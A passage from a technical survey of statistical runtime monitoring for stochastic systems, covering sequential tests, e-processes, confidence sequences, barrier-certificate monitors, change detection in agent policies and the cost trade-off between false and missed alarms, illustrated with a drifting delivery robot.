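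One late arrival outweighs 57 punctual ones as evidence. The drifted robot fails the test after 400 to 500 warnings on average, about half as many as the fixed test needs. A robot following the specified policy, which is late once in 1,000 warnings, passes after about 180 warnings.

The two error rates apply only when the true probability of being late is at most p₀ or at least p₁. If the robot is late 1.7% of the time, the total has no trend in either direction, and in about six cases out of ten the test concludes that the requirement holds. Daca and colleagues call the gap between p₀ and p₁ an indifference region, and engineers have to choose its width before the test starts.

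Monitors have used tests of this kind for some time. Sammapun, Lee and Sokolsky, in *Statistical Runtime Checking of Probabilistic Properties*, proposed statistical checks for systems that may miss some of their deadlines. *PSTMonitor* (2022) describes an earlier tool, RT-MaC, that turns a requirement into two hypotheses and chooses between them once it has enough observations. The PSTMonitor tool checks whether the messages in a communication protocol occur with the probabilities engineers specified. Quansah and Bonnah (2026) still find that tools for monitoring probabilistic requirements are largely missing, nearly a decade after the theory appeared. Their tool, SENTIL, applies Wald's test to a probabilistic version of signal temporal logic.

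### Betting against the requirement

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, so it can't detect later changes. If the robot passes after 180 warnings and a software update changes its policy after 200, the test has already finished. Dropping the test's lower boundary gives an e-process, which lets the monitor keep collecting evidence instead of declaring the requirement satisfied.

An e-process is like the capital of a gambler who bets against the requirement. The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each warning. A late arrival multiplies the capital by 0.027 / 0.01 = 2.7, and a punctual one multiplies it by 0.973 / 0.99, or about 0.983. If the robot is late exactly 1% of the time, the expected factor is

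0.01 × 2.7 + 0.99 × (0.973 / 0.99) = 1

At a lower rate, the expected factor is below 1. The gambler cannot expect to gain while the requirement holds, so a large gain is evidence that it does not. The chance of lateness at each warning must be at most 1% given everything that happened before it, but the warnings need not be independent.

The capital is Wald's likelihood ratio again. What is new is a guarantee with no end date, which comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. While the requirement holds,

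P(the capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any number N, and let the gambler stop when the capital reaches 1/α or after N warnings, whichever comes first. No bet has a positive expected gain, and the decision to stop depends only on past outcomes, so the expected final capital is at most 1. The final capital is at least 1/α if the gambler reached that level and at least 0 otherwise. Therefore

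1 ≥ (1/α) · P(the capital reaches 1/α within N warnings)

Multiplying by α gives the bound for N warnings. The bound is the same for every N, so it also holds for an unlimited run. For example, if gamblers each start with 1 unit in a game that doesn't favor them, they can't finish with more than 1 unit on average, so at most one in 100 can turn 1 unit into 100.

With a threshold of 100, a robot that meets the requirement has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering an alarm, even if the monitor checks after every warning for years. This is different from the chance that a given alarm is false, which also depends on how common faults are.

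If the robot has drifted, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.027 × 0.993 − 0.973 × 0.0173 ≈ 0.010

per warning. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The threshold is at ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so the alarm takes roughly 460 warnings. The exact average is somewhat higher, though below 562, because the late arrival that sets off the alarm usually carries the capital past the threshold. At ten warnings a day, this is about seven weeks. The test is slow because it uses only late arrivals, which are rare even after the drift, and a test on the robot's decisions needs far fewer warnings.

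Ville's inequality holds for any bets of this kind, but poor bets may never detect a violation. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), even a valid e-process can have no power to detect a false hypothesis. A robot that is late 1.5% of the time breaks the requirement, but bets designed for a rate of 2.7% lose about 0.002 nats per warning on average, and roughly three in four such robots would never trigger an alarm. The gambler can split the starting capital between bets designed for 2.7% and bets designed for 1.5%. Detecting a rate of 1.5% then takes roughly 4,800 warnings, and detecting 2.7% takes about 70 more than it did without the split. The gambler can also adjust the bets to the rate observed so far, as long as each bet is fixed before its outcome is known.

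A long period of acceptable behaviour also delays the alarm. If the robot is late at the permitted rate of 1% for 1,000 warnings and then drifts, the capital has already fallen by about 7.2 nats, and recovering that loss takes another 720 warnings.

### Intervals that hold at all times

The owner may want to know how often the robot is late as well as whether that rate is too high. A confidence sequence gives an interval for the rate after every observation, and with probability at least 1 − δ all the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval, by contrast, has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one sample size chosen in advance.

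*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains how to build a confidence sequence from e-processes. The monitor runs a separate e-process against every possible rate and rules out a rate once its e-process reaches 1/δ. The remaining rates form the interval. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever ruling out the true rate is at most δ.

Suppose that 27 of the first 1,000 warnings end in a late arrival, and that the gambler began by treating all rates as equally likely and learned from the outcomes. The 95% confidence sequence then runs from 1.2% to 5.1%. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial probabilities, runs from 1.8% to 3.9%, but it is valid only if somebody decided in advance to check at the 1,000th warning. The confidence sequence is wider because it must remain valid whenever somebody checks. It still rules out a rate of 1%, whereas the simpler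 Hoeffding interval, which runs from 0 to 7% at this sample size, does not.

A confidence sequence can also track an average that changes. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) scores each prediction against what happened next and puts a confidence sequence around the average score. The sequence estimates the average of the expected scores so far, which can change if the environment does. But this average reacts slowly to a recent change because old scores still count.

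### From transition probabilities to a bound on the requirement

If engineers have a reliable model of part of the system, they can test the requirement indirectly. Suppose they know the robot still follows its specified policy but not how often the door sticks. If it sticks with probability *q*, the robot fails to reach the charger at a given step with probability 0.1 + 0.9*q*, so it is late with probability (0.1 + 0.9*q*)³.

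If the door blocks 80 of 400 trips, a 95% confidence sequence puts *q* between 13.7% and 27.5%. The probability of lateness is then between 1.1% and 4.2%, so the robot breaks the requirement. The monitor needs about 330 trips to give a warning, compared with about 1,400 if it used the same kind of confidence sequence on late arrivals alone. This reduction depends on the model, and if the policy has changed too, the formula gives the wrong range for the probability of lateness.

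Kueffner and colleagues estimate the value of the starting state in an MDP whose transition probabilities are unknown. This value is the highest probability of reaching a goal under any policy. Earlier methods simulate some runs, compute confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, and use these to calculate bounds on the value. They repeat these steps until the bounds are narrow enough.

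Most of these methods use the full error allowance δ in every round, without correcting for repeated looks at the data. Kueffner and colleagues say that this invalidates the correctness proofs of six earlier papers, including the one by Suilen and colleagues, whose intervals appeared in the previous section. But Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the papers' programs reliably failed, because the programs use Hoeffding's bound, which is so wide that it hides the error.

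The simplest fix is to divide δ among the rounds, for example by giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. If the rounds are evenly spaced, these shares shrink so fast that the intervals never converge to the true probability. Shares proportional to 1/i² for round i avoid this. Kueffner and colleagues apply both schemes to three ordinary intervals: Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson and Bernstein, which is narrower when outcomes vary little. They compare the results with confidence sequences, including several based on betting.

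To get from probabilities to values, they first divide δ among all pairs of a state and an action, then run a separate confidence sequence for each pair. Computing the value requires averages of the form

Σᵣ P(s, a, r) · V(r)

where *r* runs over the possible next states and V(r) is the value of each. The program replaces this average with the lowest one that the data still allow, which gives a lower bound on the value. The highest one gives an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds are correct at all times, so the program can update them after each sample and use them to choose what to simulate next.

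Their most efficient method, the value test, does not estimate the probabilities one by one. That would mean dividing δ again among the next states. It runs one likelihood-ratio test on the whole distribution and looks for the distribution with the lowest average that the test has not yet rejected. This distribution gives each next state a probability proportional to

(number of times observed) / (η + V(r))

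so it takes probability from next states with high values and gives it to those with low values. The program searches for the η at which the test score is exactly 1/δ, the furthest shift that the data allow. States that have not yet occurred need separate treatment.

They tested 20 methods on standard benchmark models with between 62 and 345,120 states, and repeated each experiment ten times. For each model, they divided the number of samples each method needed by the number the best method needed. The table lists the geometric means of these ratios for some of the methods.

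| Method | Samples relative to the best method |
|---|---|
| Value test | 1.3 |
| Likelihood-ratio tests of single transitions | 1.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson, shares proportional to 1/i², updated continuously | about 2 |
| Clopper–Pearson, shares proportional to 1/i², in separate rounds | 5.9 |
| Hoeffding, shares halved each round, in separate rounds | 22 |
| Earlier sound method from 2019 | 50 |

Kueffner and colleagues report a 50-fold saving over the previous state of the art, a 2019 method, using the best method on each model. The value test alone gives a saving of about 38-fold. Better statistics account for only part of the saving. The 2019 method collects samples in very large batches, and a statistically similar method with smaller batches scored 22. Updating the bounds continuously instead of in rounds cut the Clopper–Pearson score by a factor of almost three.

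A runtime monitor could use the same confidence sequences, but it would not save as much. In the experiments, the program could choose actions and restart the simulation, whereas a monitor can use only the data that the deployed policy produces. The method also requires fully observable states, a known list of possible transitions and fixed transition probabilities.

### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

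The same kind of test can check a proof of safety while the system runs. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any safe state it must not rise on average in the next step:

E[B(next state) | current state] ≤ B(current state)

A score with these properties behaves like the gambler's capital. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value, so a system that starts with a score of 0.05 stays safe with probability at least 95%. Engineers often train a neural network to compute B, and the condition may then fail in states that the training data did not cover or when the environment changes.

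Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test this condition during a run. After each step, the monitor multiplies its capital by the betting factor

1 + λ · (B(new state) − B(old state))

The monitor sets the stake λ before it observes the new state. If the condition holds, the expected factor is at most 1. The stake cannot exceed 1 / B(old state), or the capital could become negative. For example, with a stake of 4, a rise in the score from 0.20 to 0.25 multiplies the capital by 1.2, and a fall to 0.15 multiplies it by 0.8.

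If the stake is the highest permitted at every step, the capital equals the current score divided by the starting score. Cao and colleagues compare this "direct" method with an adaptive one, which bets more when the score has been rising steadily and nothing when recent falls outweigh recent rises. The adaptive method gives less weight to older changes because an early fall in the score could otherwise hide a later rise.

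The alarm threshold can change during a run of at most K steps. At step *t* it is

a^(K − t) / α

With *a* = 1, the threshold stays at 1/α. If *a* is above 1, the threshold starts higher and falls to 1/α by the end, so a brief disturbance at the start is less likely to cause an alarm. The false-alarm probability stays within α, but the alarm can only come later than with a constant threshold, or not at all. If *a* is below 1, the threshold starts lower and the monitor reacts sooner, but the bound on the false-alarm probability rises, in one setting from α = 5% to 13.6%. Cao and colleagues prove that no fixed schedule can fall below 1/α at any step and still keep the false-alarm probability within α for every e-process.

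They tested the monitor on simulated systems, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. Each run lasted up to 400 steps, and α was 5%. These results are for a constant threshold.

| System | Certificate | Highest alarm rate from any start, direct | Highest alarm rate from any start, adaptive | Starts with alarm rates above 5%, direct | Starts with alarm rates above 5%, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
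| One-dimensional system | Valid | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| First oscillator | Valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First oscillator, disturbed from step 100 | Invalid | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| Second oscillator, neural certificate | Invalid | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

Both methods kept false alarms below 5%. With invalid certificates, the adaptive method worked from far more starting states. The direct method depends heavily on the starting score, since a score that starts at 0.001 sets off the alarm at 0.02, while one that starts at 0.05 has to reach 1.

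An alarm means that the observed run no longer supports the certificate, not that a crash is near. In a test with a threshold that started high, 47% of the disturbed oscillator's runs raised an alarm, although none left the safe region. These alarms were correct because the disturbance had made the certificate invalid. A system can also become unsafe without an alarm. With the same threshold, 43% of the second oscillator's runs left the safe region, and stopping runs at the alarm reduced this only to 23%. Some runs left before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Even a valid certificate permits some unsafe runs, since it only limits their probability.

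Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, a robot arm controlled by the policy π₀.₅ opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. They trained one certificate for each task on 20 runs without faults. They then introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm moved outside a box-shaped region around the workspace.

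The arm left the box in 83 of 180 runs with faults. Locking the arm when an alarm was raised reduced this to 19. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, too soon for the evidence to build up. None of the 30 runs without faults raised an alarm. This test used α = 10% and a threshold that started low, so the theory allows false alarms in up to 27% of runs, and 30 runs are too few to determine the true rate precisely. With a constant threshold, which keeps the 10% guarantee, the arm left the box in 40 of the runs with faults.

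Locking the arm did not help it finish its tasks. The policy completed 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the monitor and 10 with it. Completions rose to 101 only after the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the policy's movement commands.

Evaluating the certificate and updating the monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, less than 1% of the 50 milliseconds between movement commands. However, the certificate used 134 exact measurements from the simulator, including the positions of all the objects. A real robot would have to estimate many of these from its cameras, and the 0.43 milliseconds does not include the time for that estimation.

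The monitor also resets its capital at the start of each run, so α limits the chance of a false alarm in each run. With α = 5%, the monitor could raise up to five false alarms in 100 runs on average, even if the certificate is valid. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs within 5%, engineers can use α = 0.05% for each run. This raises the constant threshold from 20 to 2,000, so the monitor takes longer to detect real faults.

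## How can a change of policy be detected before a rule is broken?

A monitor can detect a change of policy much sooner by tracking how often the delivery robot goes to the charger after a warning, rather than carrying on, than by counting late arrivals. A drifted policy changes this frequency from the first warning, whereas counting late arrivals requires the robot to break its rule, usually several times, before the monitor has enough evidence.

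### Separating the policy from its surroundings

As in the calculation of trace risk, the probability of a run is the probability of its first state times all the action probabilities and all the transition probabilities:

Pr(run) = P(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · Πₜ P(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses the same split for policies that depend on the whole history.

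The monitor compares two explanations of a run by dividing the probability of the run under one by its probability under the other. If the explanations differ only in the policy, the transition probabilities cancel, so the monitor can test the policy without a model of the building. If they differ only in the surroundings, the action probabilities cancel. A monitor that sees both states and actions can therefore keep separate scores for the policy and the surroundings.

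Suppose one in 100 trips to the charger fails in the robot's model, but the new door blocks one in five. Each failed trip multiplies the score for the surroundings by 20, and each successful one multiplies it by 0.81. The logarithm of the score grows by 0.43 nats per trip on average, so the score reaches 100 after about 11 trips. The robot still chooses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the score for the policy has no upward trend.

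*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) tests for changed transition probabilities in this way. If a state is as complex as a camera image, its exact probability is hard to compute. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh, 2025) avoids that computation by learning the gradient of the log-probability from pairs of successive states.

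In a system with several agents, each agent's surroundings include the other agents. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one agent's policy change can alter the observations and rewards of the others. If a second robot starts blocking the corridor, the first robot's monitor registers a change in the surroundings.

### A running test of the robot's choices

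Gauthier and colleagues developed a test of the policy for stochastic games, in which several players act in an environment with changing states. An MDP is the case with one player. The test compares the target policy π with an alternative π₁. The score starts at 1, and after each action the monitor multiplies it by

π₁(a | s) / π(a | s)

While the player follows π, the expected value of this ratio in any state is

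Σₐ π(a | s) · π₁(a | s) / π(a | s) = Σₐ π₁(a | s) = 1

The score is therefore an e-process, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, whatever the transition probabilities are. With *n* players, the monitor keeps one score for each and raises an alarm when any score reaches n/α, which limits the chance of any false alarm to α.

For the robot, let π₁ be the drifted policy. Each "go" multiplies the score by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and each "carry on" multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. Under the drifted policy, the expected gain per choice is

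0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154 nats

A threshold of 100 corresponds to 4.6 nats, so the alarm takes about 30 choices to go off. In a typical run of 30 choices, the drifted robot carries on nine times instead of the expected three, just enough to bring the score to 100. The robot makes an average of 1.39 choices per warning, so 30 choices take about 22 warnings. For a fleet of 20 robots, the threshold rises to 2,000, which adds about 20 choices.

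The expected gain in a state *s* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies there, KL(s). Gauthier and colleagues average it over all states, weighting each by μ(s), the long-run share of time that the alternative policy spends in it. They give the following upper bound on the expected number of steps before an alarm:

(ln(1/α) + C) / Σₛ μ(s) · KL(s)

C is the most that one action can change the logarithm of the score. For the robot, C is ln 3 and the bound is 37 choices.

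The bound is too optimistic in general, though not for the robot, whose probabilities are the same at every choice. The proof treats each state as an independent draw from the long-run distribution. Suppose that the robot works in two buildings, switches between them with probability 0.001 per step, and has changed its policy only in the first. It spends half its time in each, so the bound gives an expected delay of about 74 steps. But half of all runs start in the second building, where the robot stays for 1,000 steps on average, so the true expected delay is at least 500 steps. The formula still gives the right growth rate for very high thresholds, but a bound for ordinary thresholds needs an extra term for how slowly the system moves between states.

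Gauthier and colleagues tested how the detection delay depends on the size of the deviation. In a football game on a 5 × 4 grid, the attacker's target policy was an equilibrium strategy that usually moves towards the goal. A "timid" version cut the probability of that move by 90% and split the removed probability between retreating and waiting. The attacker followed a mixture of the two policies, with weight ε on the timid one. For small ε the KL divergence is proportional to ε², so halving ε should roughly quadruple the delay. They ran 150 trials for each of five values of ε from 0.05 to 0.5, with a threshold of 20, and the delays followed this pattern. They fitted the theoretical curve to the result at ε = 0.5, so the match confirms how the delay grows as ε shrinks but doesn't test the delay's absolute length.

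Usually nobody knows the alternative in advance, so the monitor takes a weighted average of the scores for several alternatives, as the gambler split the starting capital between bets. If the true alternative has weight *w*, the monitor needs at most ln(1/w) extra nats of evidence. In a second game, a predator on a 10 × 10 grid was supposed to move at random but sometimes chased its prey. The monitor averaged over five possible strengths of chasing, and the detection delay still grew in proportion to 1/ε². In one run with ε = 0.6, seven of the predator's first eight moves went towards the prey, which raised the score from 1 to 30.

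The delivery robot's monitor also needs to test for more than one alternative policy. If it tests only for carrying on more often, and the new policy always goes straight to the charger, the score falls towards zero and never raises an alarm. Suppose the monitor gives half the weight to the drifted policy and half to one that carries on with probability 0.01. It then detects the policy that always goes to the charger after 56 choices, and needs only four or five more choices than before to detect the drifted one.

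An older approach does not compare the hypothesised behaviour with specific alternatives. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) tests whether that behaviour could have produced the observed actions. Standard methods for testing this assume independent observations, which is unrealistic when agents react to each other. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) therefore uses a test that learns the distribution of its statistic during the interaction.

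### Why late arrivals give so much less evidence

The monitor that counted late arrivals needed about 460 warnings, 21 times as many as the test of choices. Part of the difference arises because it tested the robot against the owner's cap of 1%, whereas the test of choices compares the robot with the specified policy, under which only 0.1% of warnings end in a late arrival. The table separates this effect from the rest of the difference. Its figures ignore how far the score overshoots the threshold.

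| What the monitor observes | Hypothesis it tests | Evidence per warning under drift | Warnings to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late arrivals | At most 1% of warnings end in a late arrival | 0.010 nats | 460 |
| Late arrivals | 0.1% of warnings end in a late arrival | 0.063 nats | 73 |
| Choices | The robot carries on with probability at most 0.2 | 0.039 nats | 118 |
| Choices | The robot carries on with probability 0.1 | 0.214 nats | 22 |

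Testing the specified policy instead of the cap reduces the wait from 460 warnings to 73. Observing the robot's choices reduces it further to 22, because a count of late arrivals does not distinguish a robot that carried on twice from one that went straight to the charger. A better test of late arrivals could not recover this information. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the shortest delay any method can achieve is proportional to ln(1/α) divided by the KL divergence between the two distributions, even if both are known.

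About 55% of the time, a drifted robot gets through 22 warnings without arriving late. The monitor can therefore often detect the drift before the robot breaks its rule, but not always.

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, found a similar advantage in a simulation of AI agents at a bank. A monitor that compared observed behaviour with expected behaviour raised the alarm earlier than one that watched for prohibited outcomes. They deliberately constructed the simulation with a two-stage drift, so the result shows only that an earlier warning is possible. Their measure is 1 when observed and expected behaviour match and 0 when they do not overlap at all. The drifted delivery robot would score 0.95 on this scale, although it is late 27 times as often as it should be.

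### When the policy changes partway through

The figure of 22 warnings assumes that the monitor starts when the policy changes. As in the test of late arrivals, earlier good behaviour lowers the score. After 1,000 warnings under the specified policy, the monitor needs about 600 more under the new one just to bring the score back to its starting value.

The cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which Page published in 1954, prevents this. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

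Mₙ = (ratio for action n) · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Before each action, the monitor raises any score below 1 back to 1. The table compares the two scores over six choices.

| Choice | Ordinary score | CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Go | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Carry on | 1.81 | 3.00 |
| Go | 1.41 | 2.33 |
| Carry on | 4.23 | 7.00 |
| Carry on | 12.70 | 21.00 |

CUSUM now detects the drift after about 22 warnings, however long the robot has behaved well. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. Among procedures with the same average time to a false alarm, it has the shortest average delay in the worst case over both the time of the change and the observations before it. The classical result assumes independent observations. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tze Leung Lai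 extended the theory of sequential tests and change detection to dependent data, using the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones.

The resets weaken the guarantee against false alarms. Five consecutive decisions to carry on raise the CUSUM score from 1 to 243, and a robot that runs for long enough will make them even under the specified policy, so a false alarm is certain eventually. The monitor can still guarantee the average run length, which is the expected number of choices before a false alarm.

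The proof used by Shin and colleagues can be explained with gamblers. Before every choice, a new gambler joins with 1 unit and bets against the specified policy. While the robot follows that policy, the gamblers' total capital after *n* choices is *n* on average. The CUSUM score is the richest gambler's capital, so when it reaches the threshold A, the total is at least A. The expected number of choices before a false alarm is therefore at least A.

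For the robot, a threshold of 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 choices before a false alarm, which is only ten days at ten warnings a day. A threshold of 10,000 extends this to about 2.7 years, but the monitor then needs about 43 warnings to detect the drift.

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that an average run length can conceal early false alarms. For example, a detector that raised a false alarm at the first choice for half of all robots, and after 20,000 choices for the rest, would have an average run length of about 10,000. The gambling argument rules out such a detector. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) states that the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* observations is at most m/A. With A = 10,000, that chance is at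 most 10% over the first 1,000 choices.

Saha and Ramdas also show how to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Instead of giving each new gambler 1 unit, they divide a single unit among all of them, with a share for gambler *s* proportional to

1 / (s · (1 + ln s)²)

The total capital is then an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies again. But gamblers who join late start with almost nothing. If the robot drifts after 10,000 choices, the gambler who joins at that point starts with about half a millionth of a unit. With α = 1%, the monitor needs about 89 warnings to detect the drift, twice as many as CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000. The extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change.

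### Watching rewards instead of actions

Some monitors cannot use this test because nobody has written down the policy's probabilities, or because they receive only a reward at each step. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for falling rewards that needs no model of the policy or the environment, only recorded episodes from when the system worked well.

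Rewards within an episode are correlated, and some steps are much noisier than others. In a task where the agent keeps a pendulum upright, the variance of the reward differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude. An ordinary average weights all steps equally, so noise in some steps can hide a small but consistent fall in reward in the others. Greenberg and Mannor estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the rewards and weight the steps by 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, which reduces the influence of the noisy ones. If the rewards are normally distributed and the expected reward falls equally at every step, no test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the fall. A second version of their method tests for a fall in only some of the steps.

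The program sets the alarm threshold by simulation. It draws whole recorded episodes at random, joins them into an artificial run, applies all the tests and keeps the smallest p-value. After many repetitions, it chooses the threshold at which 5% of the artificial runs would raise an alarm. Resampling whole episodes preserves the correlations within them.

The method was tested on the pendulum and on simulated running and walking tasks, with 100 runs for each change. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. When the penalty for the agent's movements rose, the new tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. The test based on the plain average did not detect it on the pendulum even when the penalty tripled.

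The weighted test failed with a longer pendulum because most rewards fell while those with the highest weights rose slightly. Running the second version alongside two standard tests solved this. But the 5% limit on false alarms applies to only one block of episodes. Over 20 blocks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% if the blocks are independent.

Greenberg and Mannor assume that the policy is fixed and that the environment may change. Their test would also detect a change of policy that lowered rewards, but it could not distinguish this from a change in the environment. It would not detect a new policy that earned the same rewards.

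*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds the most recent change so that the agent can learn a new policy from the data after it. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) compares two ways to detect disturbances: tracking reward and measuring how well an agent's states and actions predict each other. Over 168 trials with disturbances, the median detection delay was 184 observation windows with reward and 42 with the predictability measures. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same predictability monitor detected 89% of disturbances, compared with 44% for reward.

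These figures are hard to interpret because the monitor raises an alarm when any of its measures moves more than three standard deviations from normal. With four independent, normally distributed measures, the chance of at least one false alarm in 42 windows would be about 36%. *Who Drifted* (2026) shows how much such thresholds can matter when testing for changes in a language model that grades another system. On two datasets, a standard test on a rolling window raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs without drift, while an e-process raised them in 3%.

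### Where a test of the policy goes wrong

Random policies are hard to refute because any finite sequence of permitted actions could occur by chance. Deterministic policies can be refuted too easily, by a single action. If the specification gives an action probability 0, the ratio becomes infinite the first time that action appears in the log, and the monitor raises an alarm at once. The alarm is correct if the action really happened, but the log entry could be an error. Gauthier and colleagues avoided infinite ratios by mixing 5% of random play into the target policy. The players in their experiment followed this mixture, but a deployed policy may not, so engineers should check that the guarantee still holds for the deployed policy.

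If the robot should always go to the charger but engineers allow for a 1% error rate, one decision to carry on multiplies the drifted policy's score by 30, and two in a row multiply it by 900. The probabilities assumed for the drifted policy should not include zeros either. If that policy is assumed never to carry on, a single decision to carry on sets its score to 0, and the score stays there unless it is reset.

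The test can raise an alarm even when a change of policy is harmless. A retrained robot that passes a pillar on the left instead of the right has a very different policy, but it may be just as safe. To reduce such alarms, engineers can test for a range of acceptable policies instead of a single one. If the owner accepts any probability of carrying on up to 0.2, the monitor can use ratios of 0.3/0.2 for carrying on and 0.7/0.8 for going to the charger, whose expected value is at most 1 for every policy in that range. The policy that always goes to the charger then causes no alarms, but detecting the drifted policy takes about 118 warnings instead of 22. The range is also safe only while the surroundings match the model, since a sticking door makes the robot late too often even under the specified policy.

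Changes in rarely visited states take much longer to detect. If the robot's policy has changed only for night shifts, and one warning in 50 comes at night, the monitor needs about 1,100 warnings to detect the change. If the policy has changed only for fire alarms, the monitor gets no evidence until there is a fire alarm. Where engineers can influence the policy, they can make it visit informative states more often. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) defines the best policy for detecting a change in the surroundings as the one with the shortest detection delay. But such a policy may do the robot's job less well.

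A monitor that cannot see the actions may be unable to distinguish a change of policy from a change in the surroundings. With the sticking door, the specified policy reaches the charger at each step with probability 0.72. With a working door, a policy that goes to the charger with probability 0.72 has the same success rate. A monitor that sees only arrivals receives the same distribution of traces in both cases, so no amount of data will distinguish them. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) detects changed transition probabilities from the sequence of visited states, where a change of policy can look like a change in the surroundings.

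The monitor also needs access to every input the policy uses. Suppose the robot carries on exactly when it has an urgent parcel, and 10% of parcels are urgent. A monitor without access to the parcel labels records a policy that carries on with probability 0.1. If 30% of parcels are urgent in December, the monitor will probably raise an alarm within a few days, even though the policy has not changed.

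## How are false alarms weighed against missed ones?

A false-alarm rate means little until one knows which condition the alarm was supposed to report. In December, urgent parcels set off the delivery robot's monitor because the robot no longer carries on with probability 0.1, which is the condition the monitor tests. The alarm is correct by that test, but a technician who inspects the software will find the policy unchanged and call the alarm false.

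A monitor for an exact temporal rule raises no false alarms if it reads the labels correctly, because it reports a violation only when no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule. Engineers can prove this for a compiled automaton.

An alarm from a risk monitor can be correct even if no violation follows, because the monitor reports only a probability. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated, so violations follow in 25% of the cases where it reports a 25% risk. If it raises an alarm at that level, no violation will follow 75% of those alarms.

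A statistical test raises a false alarm when it rejects a true hypothesis. For the barrier certificates of Cao and colleagues, an alarm is therefore false only if the certificate is valid, whether or not the run stays safe.

Many evaluations ignore these differences and judge every alarm by how the run ended. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, and the missed-detection risk as the probability that it raises none throughout an unsafe one. By these definitions, even a perfectly calibrated monitor makes errors, and its owner has to decide how many of each kind to accept.

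### The threshold that minimises cost

Let a false alarm cost C_F and a missed alarm C_M. If the risk is r, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − r) · C_F, and staying silent has an expected cost of r · C_M. The alarm is cheaper when

r > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when the risk reaches 1%. Up to 99% of its alarms may then be followed by a safe outcome, and the owner should still want them. The limit of 0.05 used for the delivery robot implies that a late arrival is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary alarm. The formula has no term for how rare violations are, because a calibrated risk already takes that into account.

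The threshold calculation assumes that an alarm always prevents the violation. If the response to an alarm works only half the time, C_M counts for half as much, and the threshold in the example rises from 1% to about 2%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured the value of alarms for two robot-arm policies in simulation. They saved the state of the simulator and the policy at regular points, then restarted from those points 128,340 times to compare possible responses. One response was to stop the attempt, reset the scene and try again. They set the penalty for time so that a typical successful run incurs a tenth of the penalty for a reset.

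Every failure in these experiments was a run that reached the limit of 220 steps. Such a run needs a reset anyway, so an early alarm saves only the remaining steps. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had stopped moving for too long. On one of the policies, it detected 88% of failures, at step 133 on average, which saved about 0.09 resets each time. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because it threw away a good attempt and required another. With these costs, the formula above gives

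1.24 / (1.24 + 0.09) = 0.93

so the alarms pay for themselves only if at least 93% of them are real. About 66% were. Acting on them raised the cost of a completed task from 0.30 to 0.38 resets.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues express the same condition as the highest false-alarm rate that the owner can afford:

f* = p / (1 − p) · d · (saving per detected failure) / (cost per false alarm)

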